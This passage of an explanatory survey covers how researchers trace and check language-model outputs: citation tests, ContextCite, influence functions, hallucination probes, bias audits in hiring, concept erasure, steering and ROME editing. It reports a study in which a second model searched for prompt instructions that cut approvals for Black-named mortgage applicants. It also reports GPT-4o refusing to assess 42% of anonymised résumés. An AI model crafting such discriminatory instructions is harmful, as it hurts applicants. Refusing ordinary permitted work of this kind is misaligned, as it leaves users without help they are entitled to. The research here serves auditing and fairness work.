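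For relevant but uncited documents, the baseline is zero by construction. The attributable rate was 9% to 15% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles and 3% on a set about other web pages. The missing baseline therefore can't explain why Wallat and colleagues found a much higher rate, 57%. The models and prompts differed, and the citation format may also have mattered. Command R+ could attach several citations to one phrase, so it could cite the altered document and still cite the original, while Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence.

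In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

This shows that matching words can determine where a citation goes, but not that the model had answered from memory the first time. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the altered passage does contain the words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to use the passages.

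They ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. Still, the result is plausible, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the model cites the right passage.

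### Measuring which passages the model used

ContextCite ignores the citations that a model writes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead remove parts of the supplied text and measure how the probability of the original answer changes:

1. Split the text into parts, such as sentences or passages.
2. Remove a random subset and compute the probability p that the model assigns to its original answer. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
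3. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model to the results:

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the first part was present and 0 if it was missing, and the weight w₁ is that part's attribution score. LASSO fits the weights and pushes small ones to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

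In an invented example, a model is given three passages, asked what year a bridge opened, and answers "1932". Passage A gives the year, passage B dates the bridge to the early 1930s, and passage C lists the tolls. There are only eight ways to include or leave out the passages, so an analyst can run the model on all of them.

| Passages present | Probability of "1932" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | −3.0 |
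| A | 76.9% | 1.2 |
| B | 10.0% | −2.2 |
| C | 4.3% | −3.1 |
| A and B | 87.0% | 1.9 |
| A and C | 71.1% | 0.9 |
| B and C | 13.0% | −1.9 |
| A, B and C | 90.0% | 2.2 |

When the runs cover every combination of passages, an ordinary least-squares fit gives each passage a weight equal to the average log-odds of the runs that include it minus the average of the runs that omit it. For A, this is 1.55 − (−2.55) = 4.10. The weight is 1.00 for B and 0.05 for C, and LASSO would probably reduce C's weight to zero. The constant b is about −3.08. With only B and C included, the fitted model predicts −3.08 + 1.00 + 0.05 = −2.03, close to the measured −1.9.

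Removing random subsets of passages can identify sources that removing one passage at a time would miss. Suppose B also gave the year, and either passage alone raised the log-odds from −3 to 2. Removing only A or only B would leave the log-odds at 2, so both would score zero. ContextCite sometimes removes both, so each gets a weight of about 2.5. The weights still don't show that either passage alone would have been enough.

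A high score means a passage contributed to the statement, even if it doesn't support the statement. If the model had mistaken the year construction began for the year the bridge opened, the misread sentence would still score highly. This helps with verification because it shows the reader which sentence to check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences for each of its answers and asked it whether the answer followed from them. On two sets of 1,000 questions, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than showing it the whole text.

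Low scores are harder to interpret. If the model had learned the bridge's opening date in training, its log-odds might be 2 with or without the passages, and passage A would score close to zero even though it states the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three models on a set of documents and compared the score rankings from ContextCite and three similar methods before and after. The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

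The methods were also adapted to identify which passages came from the fine-tuning documents. The best result was 52%, when guessing would give 50%. A better adaptation may exist, but removing a passage from the prompt does not remove the fact from the weights. Running the model without any passages shows whether it can answer from memory, but not whether it did so when it had the passages.

ContextCite also needs dozens of runs per statement. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence through the conversations of AI agents, gives the figure as 64 forward passes, compared with one for a method that adds up attention weights. The attention method isn't dependable, though. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

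### Tracing a statement to training data

If the model answered from memory, the origin of the statement is somewhere in its training data. The ideal test would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the answers. Training a large model is far too expensive for that, so influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and z for one training example. L is the model's error on that example, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of "Berlin". ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change.

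The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L is the push that the example exerts on the weights. H⁻¹ converts that push into a movement of the weights, which is smaller in directions where the error curves sharply. ∇f converts the movement into a change in the log-probability.

For a model with a single weight, suppose ∇L = −3, H = 4 and ∇f = 2. The influence is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5, which is positive, so giving the example more weight in training would make "Berlin" more likely. If the training set has a million examples, removing this one would lower the log-probability by about 1.5 millionths. The ranking of examples is usually more informative than the size of any one score.

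For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian H would have 64 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore replace it with the simpler Gauss–Newton matrix, which they approximate in blocks small enough to invert. They still need a gradient for every training example they want to score.

Barez and colleagues also cover two alternatives that need less compute, TracIn and TRAK. TracIn uses copies of the model saved during training to measure how closely the gradient for a training example aligns with the gradient for the output. TRAK compresses the gradients before comparing them. Datamodels need far more compute because the method trains many models on random subsets of the data and then fits a linear model to the results. ContextCite applies the same idea to a prompt, so each run takes seconds and doesn't require training a model.

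Influence scores are estimates of cause and effect and can be wrong, partly because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is generally not true of large models. An example with a high score might not contain the statement, only text with a similar style or subject, and what it says might be false.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a much simpler approach. The institute publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and the tool searches those data for exact matches with the model's output. It reports maximal matching spans, which are stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data and would no longer match if they were any longer. For example, a model might write "The capital of Germany is Berlin, which has nine opera houses". If the first six words appear together in the training data but the first seven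 don't, the tool reports the six-word span and leaves out shorter pieces of it. The search is fast because the developers index the data in advance.

The reader can open the matching documents, which is much easier than interpreting an influence score. If a strange claim matches a satirical article, it probably came from there. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the statement from that document. "Has nine opera houses" could match a page about another city, and a common phrase may match thousands of documents. The search also misses paraphrases, so a statement without a match may still come from the training data.

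Both approaches require the training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the major developers keep the data for their leading models secret, and that a model's weights contain no links back to the data. For most popular chatbots, only the developer could use either approach. Even after the document behind a false statement is found, correcting the model takes further training or an edit to its weights.

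### Detecting unsupported statements from activations

Tracing a statement's origin doesn't establish whether it is true, so some researchers train probes to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They chose these entities because each begins and ends at a definite token, whereas a claim may be clear only at the end of a sentence.

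The researchers collected long answers to factual questions from five models. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. Entities with too little evidence counted as hallucinated. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In texts where the researchers had planted errors, this procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

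The linear probe scores each token from its activation in a layer close to the output. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the mistake may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of "born in 2002". A second version also trains small matrices added to the model (LoRA), which makes detection more accurate but can change what the model writes.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of its answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. For maths, the researchers scored whole solutions because there are no entities to check.

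| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The advantage was smaller on short answers from a smaller model. With Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored 0.94 on trivia and the linear probe 0.92.

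Even with an AUC of 0.90, the LoRA probe makes many errors. When it is set to wrongly flag 10% of supported entities, it catches 72% of the hallucinated ones in long factual answers. In an answer with 80 true and 20 false entities, it would flag about 14 of the false ones and 8 of the true ones. That could help an editor decide what to check, but it is too unreliable for blocking answers automatically. Obeso and colleagues found that blocking enough answers to reduce errors meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct ones. They also didn't design the probe to catch false relationships between real entities, such as a real discovery credited to the wrong scientist.

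*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses one probe to find factual claims and another to flag those that may be hallucinated. Gemma-3-12B can then retract or correct the flagged claims. Further probes score these retractions and corrections, and the scores serve as a reward for training the model. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer mistakes initially, and the rest depended on running the probes while it generated text.

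*Grounding Probes* (2026) moves the probe to a second model, which reads the finished text, so the method works on text from a chatbot whose activations are secret. These probes detect whether a supplied document supports the text, so they can't catch a mistake in the document.

It is less clear whether more complicated probes help. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes clearly beat linear ones, but *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that a well-tuned linear probe beat more complex designs. Different training data could explain the disagreement.

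### Repeated sampling and web search

Semantic entropy needs only the model's outputs. In its simplest form, an analyst asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes

entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If eight of ten answers give 1932 as the year the bridge opened and two give 1935, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. If all ten agree, it is zero. A model that gives the wrong year ten times therefore passes with a perfect score.

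Results also vary by subject. In *HalluScan* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.71 on scientific questions, and the average AUC across all detectors ranged from 0.55 on open-domain questions to 0.66 on common-sense questions.

Web search can catch a mistake that the model makes consistently, because it brings in outside evidence. Systems that use web search split an answer into separate claims and look for evidence on each. This is slow and expensive, since one sentence can contain tens of claims and each may take several searches. Search results can also be wrong or incomplete.

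Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labels from a search system, so the probes in effect approximate search with less computation and reproduce some of its mistakes. An editor could combine the two methods by searching for only the 22 entities that the probe flagged in the answer with 100 entities, if she accepts that the probe will miss about 6 false ones.

### Detectors on new topics

A detector is most useful on questions for which nobody has labelled answers yet. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly different from their training data. Their score measures how much more accurate the remaining answers become as one discards those the detector rates least likely to be correct. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a random one. The results below are for one of the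 best probes, which reads a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The model's probability for its own answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 on short answers. The probe beat it only when the training and test data came from the same dataset. On long answers, the model's probability was no better than chance (−0.01), so neither method was much use there on new data.

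The size of the drop depends partly on how the answers are graded. When a language model graded them, rather than an automatic similarity score, the probe still scored 0.45 on short answers after training on one dataset for a different task.

These results seem to contradict those of Obeso and colleagues, whose probes did as well on medical answers as on the factual answers they had trained on. But the medical test differed fairly mildly from the training data. The answers were long texts of a similar kind, the training questions covered many subjects, and the same procedure supplied the labels. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Stacey and colleagues found that this type of probe performed close to chance on their own long-answer datasets, but they scored each answer as a single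 entity, which isn't how Obeso and colleagues meant the probe to be used.

Other studies found that the signal changes with the subject. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested five models in six fields and found that the neurons associated with hallucination were mostly different from field to field. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), the best layers for detecting mistakes were 30 and 31 for maths and 14 to 16 for history.

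A probe's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers obtain their examples. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports an AUC of 0.943 on prepared pairs of correct and hallucinated answers. The direction that separated those pairs scored 0.477, no better than guessing, on text the model generated itself. A hospital or law firm should therefore collect labelled answers from its own work before using such a probe. The same study found that simple probes need relatively few examples to adapt.

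### Truth or confidence?

A probe could do well in these tests just by detecting when the model is unsure. Such a probe would miss confident mistakes, which are the most likely to mislead a reader. The probes that auditors use to look for deception may have the same weakness.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares how well linear probes and a model's own confidence separate true statements from false ones. For each model, it uses only the half of the statements on which the model's yes-or-no answer was most confident. On Geometry of Truth, a collection of simple factual statements, one type of linear probe did better than the model's confidence for all 15 models, and another type did better for 11 of them. On datasets where the models' confident answers were right 74% to 83% of the time, the probes added little.

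*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained to predict semantic entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, while probes trained on correctness labels succeeded. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty, and a model can be confident in a common misconception or reasonably uncertain about an ambiguous question.

These results are good evidence that probes can detect more than expressed confidence, but they don't establish that the probes detect truth. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the reading of a truthfulness probe on Qwen2.5-7B changed with the answer the model kept during a conversation, as one would expect if the probe detected which answer the model was committed to. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true.

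Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on text that other models had written, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. In these cases the probe has access only to the activations of the model reading the text, so it must rely on how that model processes the text, not on the writing model's uncertainty. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller reading model had not learned some of the correct but obscure facts in it. If the reading model learned a popular mistake in training, its activations may give the probe no sign of the error, and somebody will have to check the statement against outside evidence.

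## Detecting and removing bias

"Bias" can mean that a model treats women's job applications differently from men's, even if it processes every line of a CV correctly. It can also mean a gap in results between the two groups, or a gender-related pattern in the model's activations. A test for one of these can miss the others.

### Three things called bias

Unequal outcomes are differences between groups in the decisions they receive, such as a lower invitation rate for women. Measuring these differences requires only the decisions and each applicant's group.

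A model has a stereotyped association when its activations link a group to some attribute. For example, women's names may produce activations closer to those for "nurse" than to those for "engineer". Researchers look for these associations with probes or by comparing the average activations for two groups.

A model relies on an attribute if changing the attribute would change the model's decision. The attribute may be protected, such as race or gender, or it may be a shortcut, a feature that happened to correlate with the right answer in the training data.

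Suppose the hiring model uses only years of supervisory experience, and the women who apply have fewer on average. It will invite fewer women, even though changing an applicant's gender would not change its decision. Now suppose it favors women for office jobs and men for warehouse jobs. It uses gender for both kinds of job, but the two effects can cancel out and leave equal invitation rates overall.

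A model can also have internal associations with race without producing unequal outcomes, as Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They gave Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. The researchers then computed the average difference between the two groups' activations and added multiples of it to the activations for approved applications with White names. In some middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all of these approvals into rejections. Subtracting the difference for rejected applications with Black names produced few approvals.

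This shows that the direction can affect decisions, but not that it normally does. The ordinary difference is about 1% of the size of an activation, so 40 times that is a very large change. As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group, and far fewer decisions changed. But those difference vectors were much shorter, so the same multiplier changed the activations less.

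In other experiments, which are more worrying in practice, they had a second model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names only. With the most effective instruction, the approval rate was 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names. The instruction never mentioned race, although it told the model to consider the applicant's name. An audit of the original prompt would have missed this weakness.

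| Kind of bias | How to detect it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | Compare decision rates between groups | Why the rates differ, and preferences that cancel out |
| Stereotyped associations | Probes, or differences between average activations | Whether the association affects ordinary decisions |
| Reliance on an attribute | Change the attribute in the input or the activations | Attributes that nobody thought to change |

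### Swapping names and pronouns

The simplest test for reliance comes from labour economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. The test is better controlled with a language model because the same model can evaluate both versions of a résumé.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran it on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in their names. Pairs that get the same decision under both names say nothing about the gap, so it depends only on the others:

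gap = (accepted only with the White name − accepted only with the Black name) / all pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, this is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. If race made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different decisions should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how surprising the actual split is:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. All 13 newer models showed either no significant gap or a preference for Black names, which was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, at 3.01 points.

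The gap can understate how often a name changes the decision. Llama-3.1-8B gave different decisions in 15% of pairs (3,643), but most of these differences cancelled out. Some may be due to particular names rather than to race.

### Finding shortcuts with integrated gradients

Name swaps only help an auditor who already suspects names. Input attribution can suggest other suspects. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, compares the real input x with a baseline x′ that contains no information. For text, the baseline can be a set of embeddings filled with zeros. The score for entry i of the input is

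IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

F is the output to explain, such as the probability of "reject". As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real CV, and the integral averages the slope of F along the way. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the entries of its embedding.

The slope at the real input can miss a word's effect. Suppose the output is F = min(1, 2x), where x rises from 0 to 1 as the word "netball" fades in. At x = 1 the output has levelled off, so the slope is zero and the word seems irrelevant. Along the path from 0 to 1, the slope is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages to 1. The word's score is therefore 1, which is how much it raised the output.

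The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the probability of rejection is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.9 for the CV, the words' scores add up to 0.7. An auditor can average each word's score over thousands of CVs and rank the words by that average. If "netball" is near the top, she can delete it from some CVs and see whether the decisions change.

The reviewer still has to recognise which words are shortcuts. "Netball" is easy to spot in a list, but a preference for formal writing would be spread thinly over hundreds of ordinary words. A high score for "supervised" could reflect a good reason or a bad one. The scores also depend on the baseline, and a row of zeros doesn't represent a realistic CV.

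*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for possible biases. A language model reads 30 inputs and proposes attributes that might affect the audited model's decisions. It then writes versions of each input with more and less of each attribute, and McNemar's test identifies the attributes that affect decisions. The method found preferences related to Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formality of writing, which earlier manual studies of the same tasks had not covered. It can test only attributes that the language model proposes. For about a third of the biases it reported, the 95% confidence interval for the effect included zero, so an auditor should retest them on new data.

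### Causal mediation: where the bias acts

A developer who wants to fix a bias also needs to know which parts of the model carry it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied this in GPT-2 with prompts such as "The nurse said that". They measured the stereotype as a ratio:

y = probability of "he" / probability of "she"

For this prompt, y is 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", y becomes 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in y when the prompt changes:

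total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

Activation patching measures the indirect effect, which is the part of the effect that passes through one component, the mediator. The prompt still contains "nurse", but the component takes its value from the "man" prompt. If patching one neuron raised y from 0.14 to a hypothetical 0.21, its indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1, or 0.5.

Vig and colleagues found that changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them, and that changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing every neuron. The indirect effects of changing each neuron separately added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 for changing them all at once, so a developer who tested neurons one by one would badly underestimate their combined effect.

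A large effect can reflect ordinary grammar rather than prejudice, because "man" ought to make "he" more likely. Even a model with no stereotype about nurses, for which y starts at 1, would have a total effect of about 12. Some of the components this method finds may therefore be handling ordinary grammar, and deleting them could damage the model's use of pronouns.

### Erasing a direction, and getting the bias back

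The oldest way to remove a bias is to erase a direction from the activations or word embeddings, after which "nurse" might be no closer to "she" than to "he". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two debiasing methods for word embeddings and concluded that they mostly hide the bias, since gender could still be recovered from the distances between supposedly neutral words. For example, the stereotype is still detectable if "nurse" remains close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer".

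*LEACE* (2023) proved that an attribute is erased, in the sense that no linear classifier can recover it, if and only if every group has the same average activation. For any convex loss, including the usual training losses, no linear classifier can then achieve a lower average loss than the best one that ignores the activation. The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation were replaced by its group's average. When those averages are equal, every activation is replaced by the same point, so the classifier can't distinguish the groups.

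Erasing a probe's direction doesn't guarantee this, because that direction need not line up with the difference between the averages. LEACE removes the difference while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original activation.

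LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that, along some direction, women's activations are at −3 and 3 and men's are at −1 and 1. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would not change them, but distance from zero still distinguishes every woman from every man. A transformer's feed-forward blocks are nonlinear, so later layers could make the same distinction.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) identifies another gap: when a company screens for several jobs, LEACE can miss gender information that is specific to each job. Suppose that, on some feature of the model's representations, women average 1 and men −1 among applicants for office jobs, and the reverse is true among equally many applicants for warehouse jobs. The overall averages are equal, so LEACE has nothing to erase, but gender is still easy to read within either job. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*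 (2026) extends erasure beyond linear classifiers but warns that this doesn't guarantee fairness, partly because an attribute can be entangled with information that the task needs.

### Deleting features by hand

Erasure needs a named attribute and labelled examples of it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, a method that needs neither. SHIFT finds the sparse-autoencoder features that most affect a classifier's output. A person then reads the passages that activate each feature and deletes the features unrelated to the task.

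In "Sparse Feature Circuits", Marks et al. tested SHIFT on a deliberately biased dataset of short biographies, in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. A classifier trained on it could predict the labels equally well from profession or gender. Theirs, built on the small model Pythia-70M, mostly learned gender. They found a circuit of 67 features in the classifier and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promote feminine words in biographies of women.

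The table gives the results on a balanced set of male and female nurses and professors. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deleting them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
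| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Deleting features and retraining on the same unbalanced data worked almost as well as training on balanced data. Deleting 55 neurons instead raised accuracy at predicting profession to only 75.5%, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose the neurons.

SHIFT produced one of the better practical results for sparse autoencoders, but the model was tiny and the shortcut was obvious. The people judging the features had also set up the experiment, so they knew that gender was the problem. The method fails if the autoencoder has no feature for the bias. In the mortgage study, steering showed that Gemma-3-12B carried information about race, but Tripathy and Buckmann found no features that represented it in the four layers they searched, so a reviewer using SHIFT would have had nothing to delete.

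### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) report the most thorough test of removing bias from a decision that matters. They gave models real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to signal that the candidate was a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of discrimination law to several paragraphs on fairness.

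In a simple setting with little information about the employer, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, locations and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the diversity-related passages from Meta's text made little difference.

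Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects, so an employer who tested one version would have learned little about how the models would behave with another. The racial gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to write a short justification before deciding, but it came back when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. For race and for gender, they computed the difference between the groups' average activations, scaled it by how much each entry normally varies, and set its length to 1 to get a direction u. They took the directions from a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios, not from the résumés. At every layer and token, they applied

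h̃ = h − (u·h − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings along u. If the averages were 6 and 2, every activation would get a reading of 4. Simply erasing the direction would set the reading to 0, which may be far from anything the model normally computes, and in early trials this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked on résumés that signalled race only by mentioning an alumni group at a historically Black college such as Howard. Models had favoured these candidates, and removing names from the résumés would not have prevented that. The edit clearly improves on an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models, which roughly halved the bias and transferred poorly to new prompts.

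The cost varied by model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates are for the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before and after | Acceptance rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

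Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that seems doubtful for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap and a 12-point gender gap would shift the average rate by at most 12 points, provided the new rate lay between the old ones. The shift was 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient. An employer should check for this, because a screening model that treats everyone equally can still accept the wrong candidates.

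Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning. The researchers also found none when they looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her skills from government work were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Each justification is reasonable on its own, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

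### Replications and criticism from 2026

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on these résumés and found smaller biases in the same direction, about 3 to 5 points. In many cases, the model's reasoning did cite the attribute. Their count includes reasoning that mentions gender only to dismiss it as irrelevant, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result.

Most of the gaps Gao and colleagues found were even smaller, although Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. Their prompts contained no text about company culture and no demand for the top 10%, so these results don't contradict the claim that realistic details make bias worse. *BiasLab* (2026) reports a different direction of bias, citing a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases. An auditor shouldn't assume she knows which group a model will favour.

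Later evidence supports the finding that prompting fails to remove bias. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on résumés in the standard Japanese format. Women's names scored 0.16 points higher than men's on a ten-point scale, and an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. Hiding the name removed nearly all of the effect. This is much simpler than editing activations and works on models that a company can only access through an API, but it leaves other clues to gender, such as colleges, in place. Hiding names also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the résumés.

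None of these three studies repeated the activation edit, so the evidence that it works on hiring still comes from one paper, which tested four models and covered only two racial groups and two genders. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that models favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, a bias that an edit for race and gender would not be expected to fix. The direction of bias can also depend on the outcome measured. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most models rated women as more hirable but recommended paying them less.

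Even a small bias can do more harm when many employers share it. Human prejudices differ from firm to firm, so an applicant whom one employer rejects unfairly can try another. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examined the effect of language models bringing the same biases to the whole labour market, and found that rates of systemic exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. An audit of one company's model can't detect systemic exclusion, because it depends on which models the other employers use.

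## Correcting and steering model behaviour

Karvonen and Marks's edit nearly closed the racial and gender gaps in hiring decisions, but it probably also made one of the four models more lenient towards all candidates. A correction must therefore change the model's behaviour as intended, work on new inputs, and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

People can steer a model's behaviour without understanding how the model works. A company that adds "Reply in French" to every prompt gets French replies without knowing which layers handle language. Correctly explaining an error also may not be enough to fix it. Suppose researchers show that one feed-forward block supplies a wrong date. If later blocks supply the same date, changing the first block won't fix the answer. If the first block also supplies thousands of correct dates, changing it could do more harm than good.

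### Editing one fact with ROME

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is the best-known attempt to use an explanation of a model's behaviour to correct it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) located facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and then rewrote them with ROME.

Meng and colleagues located facts using the tracing procedure from the Space Needle example. Over 1,000 facts, adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks accounted for much more of the effect at that token than attention did. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's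 name.

ROME treats the second matrix of such a block, W, as a lookup table. The vector that enters the matrix is a key k (unrelated to the keys in attention), and the vector that comes out is a value, v = Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the procedure is:

1. Run short texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model and average the vectors that enter W at the last token. This average is the key k\*.
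2. Search for an output v\* that would make the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that k\* produces v\*:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Including it minimises the change to the outputs for those keys.

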